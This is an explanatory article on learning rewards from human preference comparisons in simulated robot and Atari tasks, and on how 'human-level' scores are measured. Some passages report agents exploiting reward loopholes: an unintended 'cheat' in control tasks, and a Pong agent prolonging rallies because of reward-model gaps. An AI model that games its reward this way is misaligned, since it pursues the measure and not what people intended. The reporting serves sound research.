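# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in simulated control and robotics tasks

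## Robots in simulators and the feedback people give them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a way to train a machine when nobody has written code that defines good behaviour. A person watches and judges some of the machine's behaviour, and a learning algorithm turns the judgements into a training signal. Most people now encounter the method through chatbots, but researchers developed much of it on simulated robots and video games, such as stick figures that hop or run across a flat plane, robot arms that open drawers, and old Atari games. Some of the agents trained this way have outscored people at the same task. It takes some care to establish which agents outscored which people, partly because several of the standard tasks are impossible for a person.

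### A one-legged hopper

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program provides the training signal. A common test case is a two-dimensional, one-legged figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot that must learn to hop to the right. The Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Hopper*, describes every part of the problem.

At each step, the simulator sends an observation to the learning program, called the agent. For the hopper, this is eleven numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of three joints, and six velocities. The agent returns an action, which for the hopper is three torques, one for each joint. The simulator then computes the next 0.008 seconds of physics and produces a new observation. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

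Each step also yields a reward, which is a single number:

reward = 1 for staying upright + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

An episode is one attempt at the task. It lasts 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds, unless the hopper falls first, which the software registers when the torso drops below 0.7 metres or leans by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, with γ a little below 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set γ at 0.995 for its simulated robots, so a reward 200 steps away counted for a little over a third of an immediate one. The learning algorithm is given no description of hopping; it runs the policy many times and adjusts the policy's weights to favour actions that led to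 higher returns.

A formula like this one, coded by hand, is a written reward, and even a short one contains decisions. Somebody added the point for staying upright because it helps, although it is not part of the goal of moving right. A hopper that only balances on the spot for the full eight seconds collects about 1,000 points. The Farama Foundation lists 3,800 as the threshold for the task, which means averaging roughly 2.8 metres per second without a fall.

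### Why rewards are hard to write

A reward formula for hopping can match the goal fairly closely. For other tasks, such as Christiano and colleagues' examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, it is not clear how to compute success from a robot's sensor readings. A rough formula is easy to write, but the agent will then maximise that formula, and the result may not be what anybody wanted.

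A backflip is a convenient middle case, since anyone can recognise one. The hopper's standard reward is no use for it, because a lean of 11 degrees ends the episode. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement that accompanied the research by Christiano and colleagues, describes two ways of getting the hopper to flip. In the first, the team spent two hours writing a new reward function. In words, it comes to:

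backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × torso height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

Joint power here is each joint's torque multiplied by the speed at which it is turning, summed over the three joints. The formula has no term for a flip or a landing. The reward rises when the torso spins backwards, and rises further if the torso is high off the ground and the joints are driving hard. The hope was that whole somersaults would be the best way to keep collecting this reward. They were, and the robot learned to flip.

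In the second method, a person looked at about 900 pairs of short clips of the hopper and picked the clip in each pair that was closer to a backflip. A second network learned to predict those choices and supplied the reward. This took less than an hour of the person's time and about 70 hours of simulated experience for the hopper. OpenAI considered the resulting flip much more elegant than the hand-coded one.

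This comparison is anecdotal evidence, since it covers one behaviour, tried once each way. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and also judged the elegance of the results. Neither time includes the work of building the learning system. The team also hand-engineered a reward for this behaviour in two hours, despite the paper's claim that it is unclear how to do so for behaviours like this one. The comparison still illustrates that judging a behaviour can take less of a person's time than coding it when the behaviour is easy to recognise but awkward to describe.

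### The simulators and their tasks

Most of the experiments on simulated robots use a few shared environments. MuJoCo, short for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact", is a physics engine that, according to *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021), began as a tool for model-based control and entered deep reinforcement learning around 2015 with simple walking robots. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) introduced a toolkit with a single programming interface for many tasks, including ones with MuJoCo robots such as the hopper. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes its maintained successor. The DeepMind Control Suite also uses MuJoCo and has similar robots. Almost all of its tasks give a reward between 0 and 1 per step, so the maximum total reward for a 1,000-step episode in those tasks is 1,000.

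*Meta-World* (2019) moved from walking to handling objects. It has 50 tasks for one model of robot arm, such as closing a drawer or picking something up and placing it. Researchers measure performance on it by success rate. It is still in regular use; *METTA* (2026), for example, tests a new learning method on it. Isaac Gym, from NVIDIA, runs the physics on a graphics processor, so thousands of copies of a robot can practise at once. The Arcade Learning Environment presents Atari 2600 games as reinforcement learning problems, with the game score as the reward.

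Simulators suit this research for practical reasons. Deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which a simulator runs much faster than real time. Simulated crashes do no damage, whereas a real self-driving car that learned by hitting road barriers, an example from Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), would be expensive and dangerous. After a fall, the program puts the robot back at the start. A simulated task also usually comes with a written reward function, which researchers can hide from the agent during training and use afterwards to test it.

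Hiding the reward from the agent properly takes attention to detail. Christiano and colleagues noticed that ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals that falling matters, so they removed the early endings and added a penalty to the hidden reward instead. They also dropped the penalty for large torques because a person watching a video cannot see torque. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score.

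The written reward can also be used to answer the comparison questions automatically. A program called a scripted teacher picks whichever clip earned more of the hidden reward. It is fast, free and perfectly consistent. The distinction matters when interpreting results, because an agent that learned from a scripted teacher has not learned from people, even if the method has "human feedback" in its name.

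The written reward is not always a good measure of performance either. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, note that it is surprisingly easy to write a task that an agent can solve by an unintended "cheat". They ran learning agents on every task and revised the designs until they had removed the loopholes they could find. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, found that a second set of reward functions had at some point replaced Meta-World's original ones without proper documentation, and that published papers were comparing scores across the two. In the pick-and-place task, the original reward climbs to about 1,200 per step, while the newer one stops at 10, in line with the other tasks. When McLean and colleagues retrained existing methods on a set of ten tasks, PaCo's success rate was 26.2% with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new,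 and MOORE's was 61.4% and 83.2%. The change made no clear difference to MAML, a meta-learning method. Specialists wrote both sets of rewards, for short tasks with one arm, yet the choice between them nearly tripled PaCo's success rate.

Atari games belong here alongside robots because the problem has the same form. Many times a second, the agent observes, acts, and observes the result. Christiano and colleagues ran games and robots through the same Gym interface with the same basic method. An Atari agent sees screen images and chooses among joystick moves, while the hopper receives joint angles and sets torques. A more important difference for comparisons with people is that people can play Atari. Tassa and colleagues note that the games went through more than ten person-years of testing, and that nothing similar was possible for their own suite because humans cannot solve continuous control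 tasks of this kind. The hopper, for example, needs three torques 125 times a second, so there is no human score to compare it with.

### Forms of feedback

People can still judge what they cannot do, and the forms of feedback differ mainly in how much they ask beyond that.

To make a comparison, a person watches two clips, usually a second or two long, and says which is better. The answer is called a preference label. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds over a typical pair and could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". They had no background in the method and received only brief instructions. For the hopper, the instructions were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right, and to use its height to break ties. So on benchmark tasks like this one, somebody had still specified the goal, but in English instead of code. The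 researchers chose comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give consistent numerical scores. However, each answer carries only about one bit of information.

With evaluative feedback, the person judges one piece of behaviour on its own, either as good or bad or with a number. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes an interface for collecting several kinds of feedback, notes that the judgement may cover a single step or a whole episode. The person has to remember the standard they are applying. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so the same behaviour gets less praise later, though they had not tested this. If the agent is acting live, the person must also be quick. In one of Knox and Stone's tasks, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and they assumed that nobody responds in under 200, so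 a key press always referred to earlier behaviour.

With a recording, a person can give feedback without rushing, watching one stretch of behaviour and marking the moments when it got better or worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes this separately as inter-temporal feedback. Marking a recording takes more attention than choosing between two clips, because the person has to decide where each change happened, but the marks identify for the learner which moments mattered.

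Demonstrations are far more demanding, because the person has to do the task. The agent can then copy the recorded actions (behavioural cloning), or an algorithm can infer a reward that would explain them (inverse reinforcement learning). *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) states the usual assumption that the demonstration is optimal by the person's own standards. This is a strong assumption when someone is steering an unfamiliar robot with a joystick. Knox and Stone point out that some machines have more moving parts than a simple interface can control, and that others, such as a simulated helicopter, need an expert operator. A person who can't fly the helicopter may still be able to tell good flying from bad.

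In a correction, a person improves on something the agent has already done, either by pushing the robot into a better position or by naming a better action. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes corrections, which are relative to a particular attempt and cover a few steps, from demonstrations, which stand on their own and often cover an entire episode. A person giving a correction doesn't need to be able to perform the whole task, but must know what would have been better at that point, which is more than a comparison requires.

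### Work before 2017

All the early experiments were small, and in some of them programs took the place of human experts. Knox and Stone used human trainers, nine for Tetris and nineteen for Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The trainers gave feedback with two keys, and the system, TAMER, learned a linear model over features that the researchers had designed. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, a simulated robot reached the end of a maze after demonstrating an average of 39 policies, compared with 140 when the search used the rankings directly without learning a model of them. Their follow-up, *APRIL* (2012), needed about 15 rankings for Mountain Car and for a toy model of cancer dosing. Programs emulated the expert's rankings in these tests. The 2012 software grouped the agent's own sensor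 and motor readings into clusters and described each attempt by the share of time it spent in each cluster, so Christiano and colleagues were not quite right when they later described the work as relying on hand-coded features. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, did use hand-made features, but otherwise came closest to the later method of Christiano and colleagues. Its learner asked about pairs of short clips, most of them ten to twenty steps long, on four tasks that included balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a bicycle upright. In Mountain Car, 50 well-chosen questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones. An automated expert answered all the questions using a target policy that the researchers had designed by hand.

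## Learning a reward from comparisons of short clips

The 2017 algorithm of Christiano and colleagues uses pairs of short clips, as Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had, but replaces the hand-made features with neural networks. One network is the policy, and another is the reward model, which takes an observation and an action and outputs the reward as a single number. The reward model can be small. For the simulated robots it had two layers of 64 units, and for Atari it was an image network that took the four most recent screens.

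### Three processes at once

Training consists of three processes that run side by side:

1. The policy controls the robot or plays the game, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software cuts pairs of clips from the resulting behaviour and sends them to a person, who compares them.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the person's answers so far.

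Three processes run without waiting for one another: the agent practices, people compare clips of its practice, and the reward model is trained on their answers. The agent then practices with the updated reward model. People do only a small share of the work because the reward model scores every step of practice. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

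Because the reward model keeps changing, Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that learn only from the current policy's latest experience and then discard it (trust region policy optimisation for the robots, advantage actor-critic for Atari). Rewards from an outdated reward model therefore don't accumulate, but the agent needs a great deal of practice.

### From answers to rewards

Nobody specifies how many points a moment of behaviour deserves. The only data are choices between clips, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. Add up the predicted rewards over each clip and call the totals R(A) and R(B). The model assumes that

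P(person prefers A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Suppose the totals are 3.0 for clip A and 2.0 for clip B. Then e³ is 20.1, e² is 7.4, and the predicted probability that the person picks A is 20.1 / 27.5, or 0.731. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 13.0 and 12.0 would give the same probability. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

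To fit the reward model, the software minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −[μ(A) × ln P(A) + μ(B) × ln P(B)]

where μ records the answer. If the person picks A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0, and the loss in the example is −ln 0.731 = 0.31. If the person picks B, the loss is −ln 0.269 = 1.31, and the next training step raises the predicted rewards in clip B and lowers those in clip A. For a tie, μ is one half for each clip. The loss is then lowest when the totals are equal, so a tie pulls them together. The software discards a "can't tell".

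Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. Adding a constant to the reward at every step adds the same amount to two clips of equal length, so the predicted preference probabilities don't change. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the reward model's output to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. That is harmless if every episode has the same length, but if episodes can end early, the constant can reverse the task. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a small grid world where the agent loses a point per step until it reaches a goal, so it should hurry. Adding two points to every step makes the agent gain a point per step, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings, which also protected them from this problem.

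### Allowing for mistakes

In the plain formula, the predicted chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the gap between the clips grows. People don't behave like that, since anyone can press the wrong key, even on an easy pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the prediction to

0.9 × P + 0.1 × 0.5

For totals of 3.0 and 2.0, the allowance only lowers the probability from 0.731 to 0.708, but it matters more when the totals are far apart. If they differ by 10, the plain formula gives the lower-scoring clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, and a person who picks it by mistake produces a loss of about 10. With the allowance, the predicted probability never falls below 5%, so the loss never exceeds about 3 (−ln 0.05), however wide the gap.

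The allowance affects training more than those two losses suggest, because training responds to the slope of the loss rather than its size. Narrowing the gap by one point would cut the loss by almost one without the allowance, but by only about a thousandth with it, so a single mistaken answer barely changes the reward model. A correct answer has just as little effect when the reward model is confident but wrong, so it helps to keep predictions from becoming extreme. Christiano and colleagues did this by penalising large network weights, tuning the penalty to keep the loss on held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers.

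### Which clips to ask about, and when

The reward model consists of three networks. Each trains on its own random resample of the answers, and the agent receives the average of their rescaled outputs. The variation between the networks' predictions also gives a rough measure of uncertainty, which the software uses to choose questions. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each network predict the winner of each pair, and sends the person the pairs on which the predictions vary most, since an answer should add little information where the networks already agree.

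The questions come quickly at first and then slow down. For the robots, a quarter of the answers concerned clips from an untrained policy moving at random. After that, the rate of questions was proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of steps the agent has practised. The rate has halved by two million steps and is down to a quarter by six million. Early answers give the agent something sensible to maximise, and the later ones cover behaviour that did not exist at the start. In the Atari games, the software also fitted the reward model to only the latest 3,000 answers, so that old clips would not drown out new ones.

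### What the parts contribute

In ablation tests, Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm one at a time and measured the effect on performance. A scripted teacher gave 700 answers per run on the robot tasks and 5,500 on Atari. They did not test removing the 10% allowance for mistakes, and these tests could not have shown its value because the scripted teacher never makes mistakes.

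On the robot tasks, comparing single frames instead of clips worked much worse and would have needed significantly more comparisons to catch up. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so the team chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to the clip's length. This was 1.5 seconds for the robot tasks and 1.7 seconds for Atari.

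Another test replaced each comparison with the clip's exact score. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though a score contains more information than a choice between two clips. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the scale of the rewards, which varies widely and makes exact totals hard to predict. Neither form was consistently better on Atari, where they had already reduced each reward to little more than its sign. Choosing questions by disagreement also gave mixed results, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

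Collecting every label at the start of training sometimes produced a Pong agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. The agent kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

This is probably because a reward model is only reliable for behaviour like that in its clips. Clips of a beginner playing Pong contain many missed balls and few deliberate winning shots, so a reward model fitted to them captures only part of the goal. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no clip covered. The model's reward estimates for these situations are guesses, and training pushes the policy towards the highest ones. Fresh labels fix this because they compare clips from the current policy. Once endless rallies appear in the clips, a person can compare one with a winning shot and pick the shot.

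### Exploring first and reusing old experience

The 2017 algorithm wastes early comparisons on clips of random twitching, which are hard to judge and cover few situations, and its agent discards experience after using it once. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss and the ensemble of three, but changed other parts of the training.

A PEBBLE agent begins by exploring for 10,000 steps before anybody answers a question. Its reward in this phase is for novelty:

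novelty reward = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour among all stored states)

The agent earns more reward for reaching states far from all those already stored, so it explores a wide range of the positions its body can reach. By the time people start comparing clips, the clips show varied and fairly coherent movement. This exploration takes simulated time but no human effort.

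PEBBLE also switches to an off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic, which stores all experience in a buffer and learns from it repeatedly. A changing reward model normally causes problems for this approach, because each stored step carries a reward predicted by an older version of the model. Lee and colleagues solve this by recalculating every reward in the buffer whenever the reward model changes. Each new batch of answers therefore updates the rewards for all the agent's past experience, including its exploration.

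After exploration, the algorithm repeats a cycle. It asks for a batch of clip comparisons, refits the reward model, and relabels the replay buffer with the new rewards. It then collects new experience and updates the policy until the next batch is due.

Lee and colleagues tested the parts of their method on a four-legged walking robot, using 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher. Relabelling improved performance significantly, and exploration improved it further. Asking about the pairs whose outcome was most uncertain worked better than asking about random pairs on this robot, but not on two simpler ones. Together with the mixed results from 2017, this suggests that selecting questions by uncertainty helps mainly on harder tasks.

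The researchers taught the hopper a backflip with 50 labels, compared with about 900 in 2017, although nobody scored the two backflips on a common scale.

### Whether people judge reward or regret

All of this assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. Knox and colleagues question that assumption with another example from the grid world, in which an agent loses a point per step on the way to a goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps directly away. Both clips total −2, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts an even split, but most people would surely prefer the first.

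Their alternative is that people judge regret, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best available. The regret of a single step is

V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

Here V*(s) is the return that a perfect policy would collect from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the return from taking the agent's action a and then following that policy. Each step towards the goal has a regret of 0. Each step away has a regret of 2, one point for the wasted step and one for the step back. The two clips have total regrets of 0 and 4. The same exponential formula, applied to negative regret, predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

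Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The task was to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards expressed in dollars. After excluding participants who had misunderstood the task, the team had 1,812 answers from 50 people. On held-out answers, the average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 50%, 54% and 57% for the answers people actually gave. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

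The regret model also produced near-optimal policies more often with sets of about 18 to 90 answers. From about 180 answers upwards, both models always produced them. The regret model makes a demanding assumption of its own, that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this will be less true when the judge has less expertise.

The wording of the question may affect which model fits. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and not to worry about how the agent got into its situation. That is close to telling them to sum the rewards. Knox and colleagues suspect that training and the interface can move people towards judging either outcomes or decisions, so the evidence from the van task may not carry over to the 2017 experiments.

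The older method may still work even if people do judge regret. A reward model fitted to regret-based answers learns something close to negative regret, which researchers call the optimal advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of treating the optimal advantage as a reward. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) prove that an agent maximising the exact optimal advantage in this way has the same best policy as under the true reward. This guarantee requires the exact optimal advantage, which a reward model fitted to a few hundred answers only approximates.

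### Learning the policy without a reward model

Hejna and colleagues also found a way to skip the reward model altogether. In a version of reinforcement learning that rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, the optimal advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives it:

A*(s, a) = α × log π*(a | s)

where π* is the best policy and α sets how much variety counts. Substituting this into the regret formula leaves an expression that contains only the policy. Suppose α is 1, there is no discounting, and each clip has two steps. The current policy gives the actions in clip A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.20, and those in clip B probabilities of 0.2 and 0.25, which multiply to 0.05. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. Training adjusts the policy directly until such predictions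 match the answers, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models, is a special case in which each clip is one step long and both start from the same state.

Contrastive Preference Learning works offline, learning from a fixed set of recordings. This could cause the problem that Christiano and colleagues had in Pong, so offline methods keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, where the labels still apply. Hejna and colleagues, for example, add a term to the loss that favours actions found in the recordings.

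The new method beat P-IQL, which fits a reward and then runs offline reinforcement learning on it, on five of six Meta-World tasks when the policy received the robot's state directly. With camera images and one comparison per pair of clips, the two were about equal on most tasks. The new method needed 10.2 hours of computing, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and used less than a quarter as many parameters. However, these tests give little evidence about human judgement. The labels came from an expert program that ranked clips by regret, so they fit the theory by construction, and even the sparsely labelled sets had up to 10,000 comparisons.

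Results with human labels were mixed. With 100 human answers about a hopper, the method scored 109 on the benchmark's scale and P-IQL scored 89. With 500 answers about a two-legged walker, the method scored 48 and P-IQL scored 72. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walker's labels fit the regret model badly because one person produced them by following a rule planned in advance. That explanation is plausible, and it implies that the choice of model depends heavily on who answers and how.

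In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) criticize existing methods for interpreting clips as if an optimal policy had produced them, and they add information about the policy that actually produced each clip. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) repeats the criticism of summed reward and builds on Hejna and colleagues' method.

### Rewards for clips, used one step at a time

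Another objection, which applies to both reward and regret models, is that people's answers constrain only the total for a clip, while the learning algorithm uses the value of each step. If a five-step clip has a total of 3.0, the reward model could assign 0.6 to every step, or 3.0 to the first and 0 to the rest, or 5.0 to one, −2.0 to another and 0 to the rest. All three fit the person's answer equally well but would teach the agent quite different things.

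Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, respond by never using the step values separately. Their method learns an advantage for each clip and then has the policy imitate the recorded clips, with a weight on each:

weight = e^(clip advantage / λ)

The setting λ controls how selective the imitation is. If λ is 1, the policy copies each action in a clip with a total of 3.0 about 2.7 times as strongly as each action in a clip with a total of 2.0. Taranovic and colleagues choose λ so that, in effect, a tenth of the Meta-World clips contribute to each update.

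They tested the objection by training the policy with the same kind of advantage model but updating it either by clip or by step. Across ten Meta-World tasks with 500 labels, updates by clip reached 78% success, and updates by step reached 67% or 63%, depending on the type of network. With 50 labels, the figures were 51–52% and 40–44%. In another test, they fitted the model once on clips of 64 steps and then updated the policy with progressively shorter pieces. Success fell from 78.2% with the full 64 steps to 64.3% with eight.

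The 2017 study found that people need clips to judge behaviour at all. Longer clips give the person more context but leave more ways to divide the credit among the steps.

Taranovic and colleagues recorded their clips in a way that favours their method. The clips came from four policies of different skill, so the actions within a clip tended to be similarly good or bad, and giving them all the same weight was reasonable. The team says that step-by-step weights would probably do better if good and bad actions were mixed at random, and lists the uniform weight as a limitation. Despite the objection to step-by-step rewards, the 2017 algorithm and PEBBLE both use them successfully, with a steady supply of new clips. The same kinds of step recur in different combinations across those clips, which should narrow down the value of each kind.

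Taranovic and colleagues also had ten people, none of them authors, label 50 pairs each for two tasks. In the door-opening task, the better version of their method succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the best competing method and 74% for plain behavioural cloning. In the button-pressing task, its lead over the best competing method was two percentage points, well within the uncertainty.

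### How many labels are enough

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *STAR* how two errors reinforce each other when labels are scarce. The reward model overfits the few labels it has, and the agent exploits the resulting errors, which inflates its estimates of how good its actions are. Their method restrains both the reward model and the policy. They report performance 34.8% higher than earlier methods when the agent can keep practising, and 29.7% higher offline.

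Most other work since PEBBLE has tried to learn more from each answer or to use other sources of information. SURF generates extra labels from the reward model's predictions, and RUNE steers exploration towards behaviour whose reward is uncertain. *Meta-Reward-Net*, by Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), trains the reward model so that the value estimates the agent learns from it also agree with the person's answers.

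Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, record 50,000 steps of random movement, label every step with the lowest possible reward, and train the reward model on them before asking any questions. The labels are slightly wrong, since random movement is occasionally useful, but they let the reward model learn that such movement is bad without human answers. This pretraining significantly improved results in 23 of 36 combinations of task and method with a scripted teacher, and made none significantly worse. In a study with 16 people, it also beat plain PEBBLE on two tasks, with 40 answers for swinging up a pendulum and 48 for swinging up a pole on a cart. These tasks are among the simplest, picked because they need few answers, and 12 of the 16 participants had a background in AI or machine learning.

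The studies that use the fewest human answers rely heavily on other data. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports using five human answers to train a real robot arm to lift a banana, and ten to train it to open a drawer. The system also had 50 recordings per task of a person steering the arm by keyboard, half of them successful, and it labelled another 2,000 to 3,000 pairs of clips itself. It outperformed both behavioural cloning and a version that used only the human answers. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) gets labels from a model that relates images to text, and selectively asks a person or a larger model for better ones. Researchers are also still studying how to choose the questions. *OPRIDE* (2026) tests a new selection method against selection by disagreement,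 the approach used in 2017.

The tasks and additional data behind these counts differ too much for the counts to show a steady fall from 5,500 labels to five. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still treats 2,000 pairs as the standard number for offline benchmarks. In Taranovic and colleagues' ten-task comparison, a small number of labels without outside help brought at best a modest gain. Plain behavioural cloning on the smaller set of recordings succeeded 46% of the time. With 50 labels added, the best method succeeded 52% of the time and Contrastive Preference Learning 43%. With 500 labels and the larger set of recordings that came with them, the best method reached 78%, compared with 57% for cloning.

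Most published label counts are also not counts of human answers. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half tested their algorithms with anyone other than the authors.

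## What "human-level" is measured against

A curve labelled "human" in a training plot usually shows the performance of an agent that learned from people's labels, not how well people perform the task. It appears next to curves for agents that learned from a scripted teacher. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), for example, contractors compared the clips, but an agent played the games. In Breakout, agents trained on the contractors' labels scored clearly lower than agents trained on a scripted teacher's labels. Anyone who mistook the "human" runs for human play would wrongly conclude that people are worse than the agent at Breakout.

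Some papers plot human performance. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) shows two human baselines for the Atari game Bowling, the average score of the people who trained the agents and the score of a professional game tester. An agent can score above one and below the other, so "better than humans" means little unless the paper specifies which humans.

### Who the human is

Comparing an agent with its own trainer shows whether people can teach a machine to do something better than they can do it themselves. But the trainer may be a beginner. The nine trainers in Warnell and colleagues' experiment each played two games of Bowling, which is a small sample of anyone's ability, and those games were also their introduction to Bowling.

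Agents that start from demonstrations are naturally compared with the demonstrator, because an agent that only imitates cannot do much better than the person it copies. Ibarz and colleagues used recordings of an expert game tester, whose play varied in quality from game to game. They describe the expert's play in the racing game Enduro as relatively poor, and Enduro is the only game in which their agents were superhuman under every condition. In Breakout, the expert never tunnelled through the wall of bricks to bounce the ball around behind it, which is the best-known way to get a high score.

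Other studies recruit ordinary people and give them the agent's role. In DeepMind's experiments in a simulated house, for instance, people carried out the same kinds of instructions as the agent. This comes closest to the everyday meaning of "human-level", but the result depends on how much practice people get and how hard they try.

In competitive games, the human can be a champion opponent. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) gives three examples: AlphaGo against Lee Sedol at Go, OpenAI Five at Dota 2, and AlphaStar against the professional player Mana at StarCraft II. These matches don't require a reference score, and the human has a strong incentive to play well.

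For robots, the human baseline is often a teleoperator, someone who steers the machine with a joystick or similar device. A teleoperator's success rate depends on the device and the camera view as well as the person's skill.

The last kind of comparison is between an agent trained on people's judgements and one trained on a reward function that a specialist wrote, so no human performs the task. OpenAI reported in 2017 that agents trained on feedback sometimes do better because "the human shapes the reward better than whoever wrote the environment's reward". Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward functions, is also compared with human-written rewards. An agent can beat "the human" in this sense at a task that no person could perform. The same OpenAI announcement describes some of its agents' results as superhuman but gives no human scores.

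### The human-normalised score

Scores in different games are on different scales, so researchers convert them before averaging. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the usual formula:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "agent", "random" and "human" are the average scores of the agent, random play and a chosen person. Random play corresponds to 0% and the chosen person to 100%.

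Suppose random play scores 100 points in an invented game and an agent scores 600. If the person chosen for comparison averages 1,100, the agent's normalised score is 100 × 500 / 1,000, or 50%. If the person averages 300, it is 100 × 500 / 200, or 250%. With a beginner who averages 150, it is 1,000%, even though the agent's play is the same in all three cases. A weaker player makes the denominator smaller, so the normalised score grows without limit as the person's average falls towards that of random play.

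This also distorts averages over many games. A few games with weak references can produce percentages in the thousands and dominate the mean, so papers often report the median. Another option is the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results before averaging.

### The Atari reference scores

The standard human scores for Atari come from DeepMind's 2015 work on the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned 49 games from the screen image and the score. A professional games tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each, and the average became the human score. The tester used the same emulator as the agent, at normal speed with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload. DeepMind considered an agent comparable to the tester if it reached at least 75% of the human score, which DQN did in 29 of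 the 49 games.

The conditions were well matched, but two hours is not much practice, and the tester was a professional game tester, not a specialist in each of these 49 games. Toromanoff and colleagues label the result a "beginner" baseline in one of their charts.

Researchers still use these references. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reproduces the values for 26 games from DeepMind's DQN Zoo software. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human 30.5, a gap of only 28.8 points. Clearing the first screen of bricks is worth 448 points, so an agent that stops there has a human-normalised score of about 1,550%. In Private Eye, the gap is almost 70,000 points. The same percentage therefore represents very different levels of play from game to game. The 2015 set also lacks some games, so *ANO* (2026), which tests a new training algorithm, takes its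 references for three of them from another paper, where the human scores are suspiciously round: 3,000, 4,000 and 3,000.

### Comparison with record scores

Toromanoff and colleagues looked up the world records for 58 Atari games and scored them with the usual formula. The median record was 4,400% of the reference and the mean was 99,300%. The original version of Rainbow, then a leading agent, had a median of about 200%, which papers would normally describe as superhuman.

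They then replaced the tester's score with the record, so that 100% meant matching the best known human play. Their improved agent, Rainbow-IQN, had a median score of 3.1% on this scale and beat the record in four games.

Time limits were part of the problem. Many papers let agents play for up to 30 minutes per episode, while the tester had stopped at five. In easy games such as Atlantis, the agent never dies and its score rises steadily with time, so the longer limit alone can multiply the score by six. But record holders sometimes played for hours, so an agent capped at 30 minutes cannot match them. Toromanoff and colleagues removed the cap and ended an episode only after five minutes without reward, or after 100 hours.

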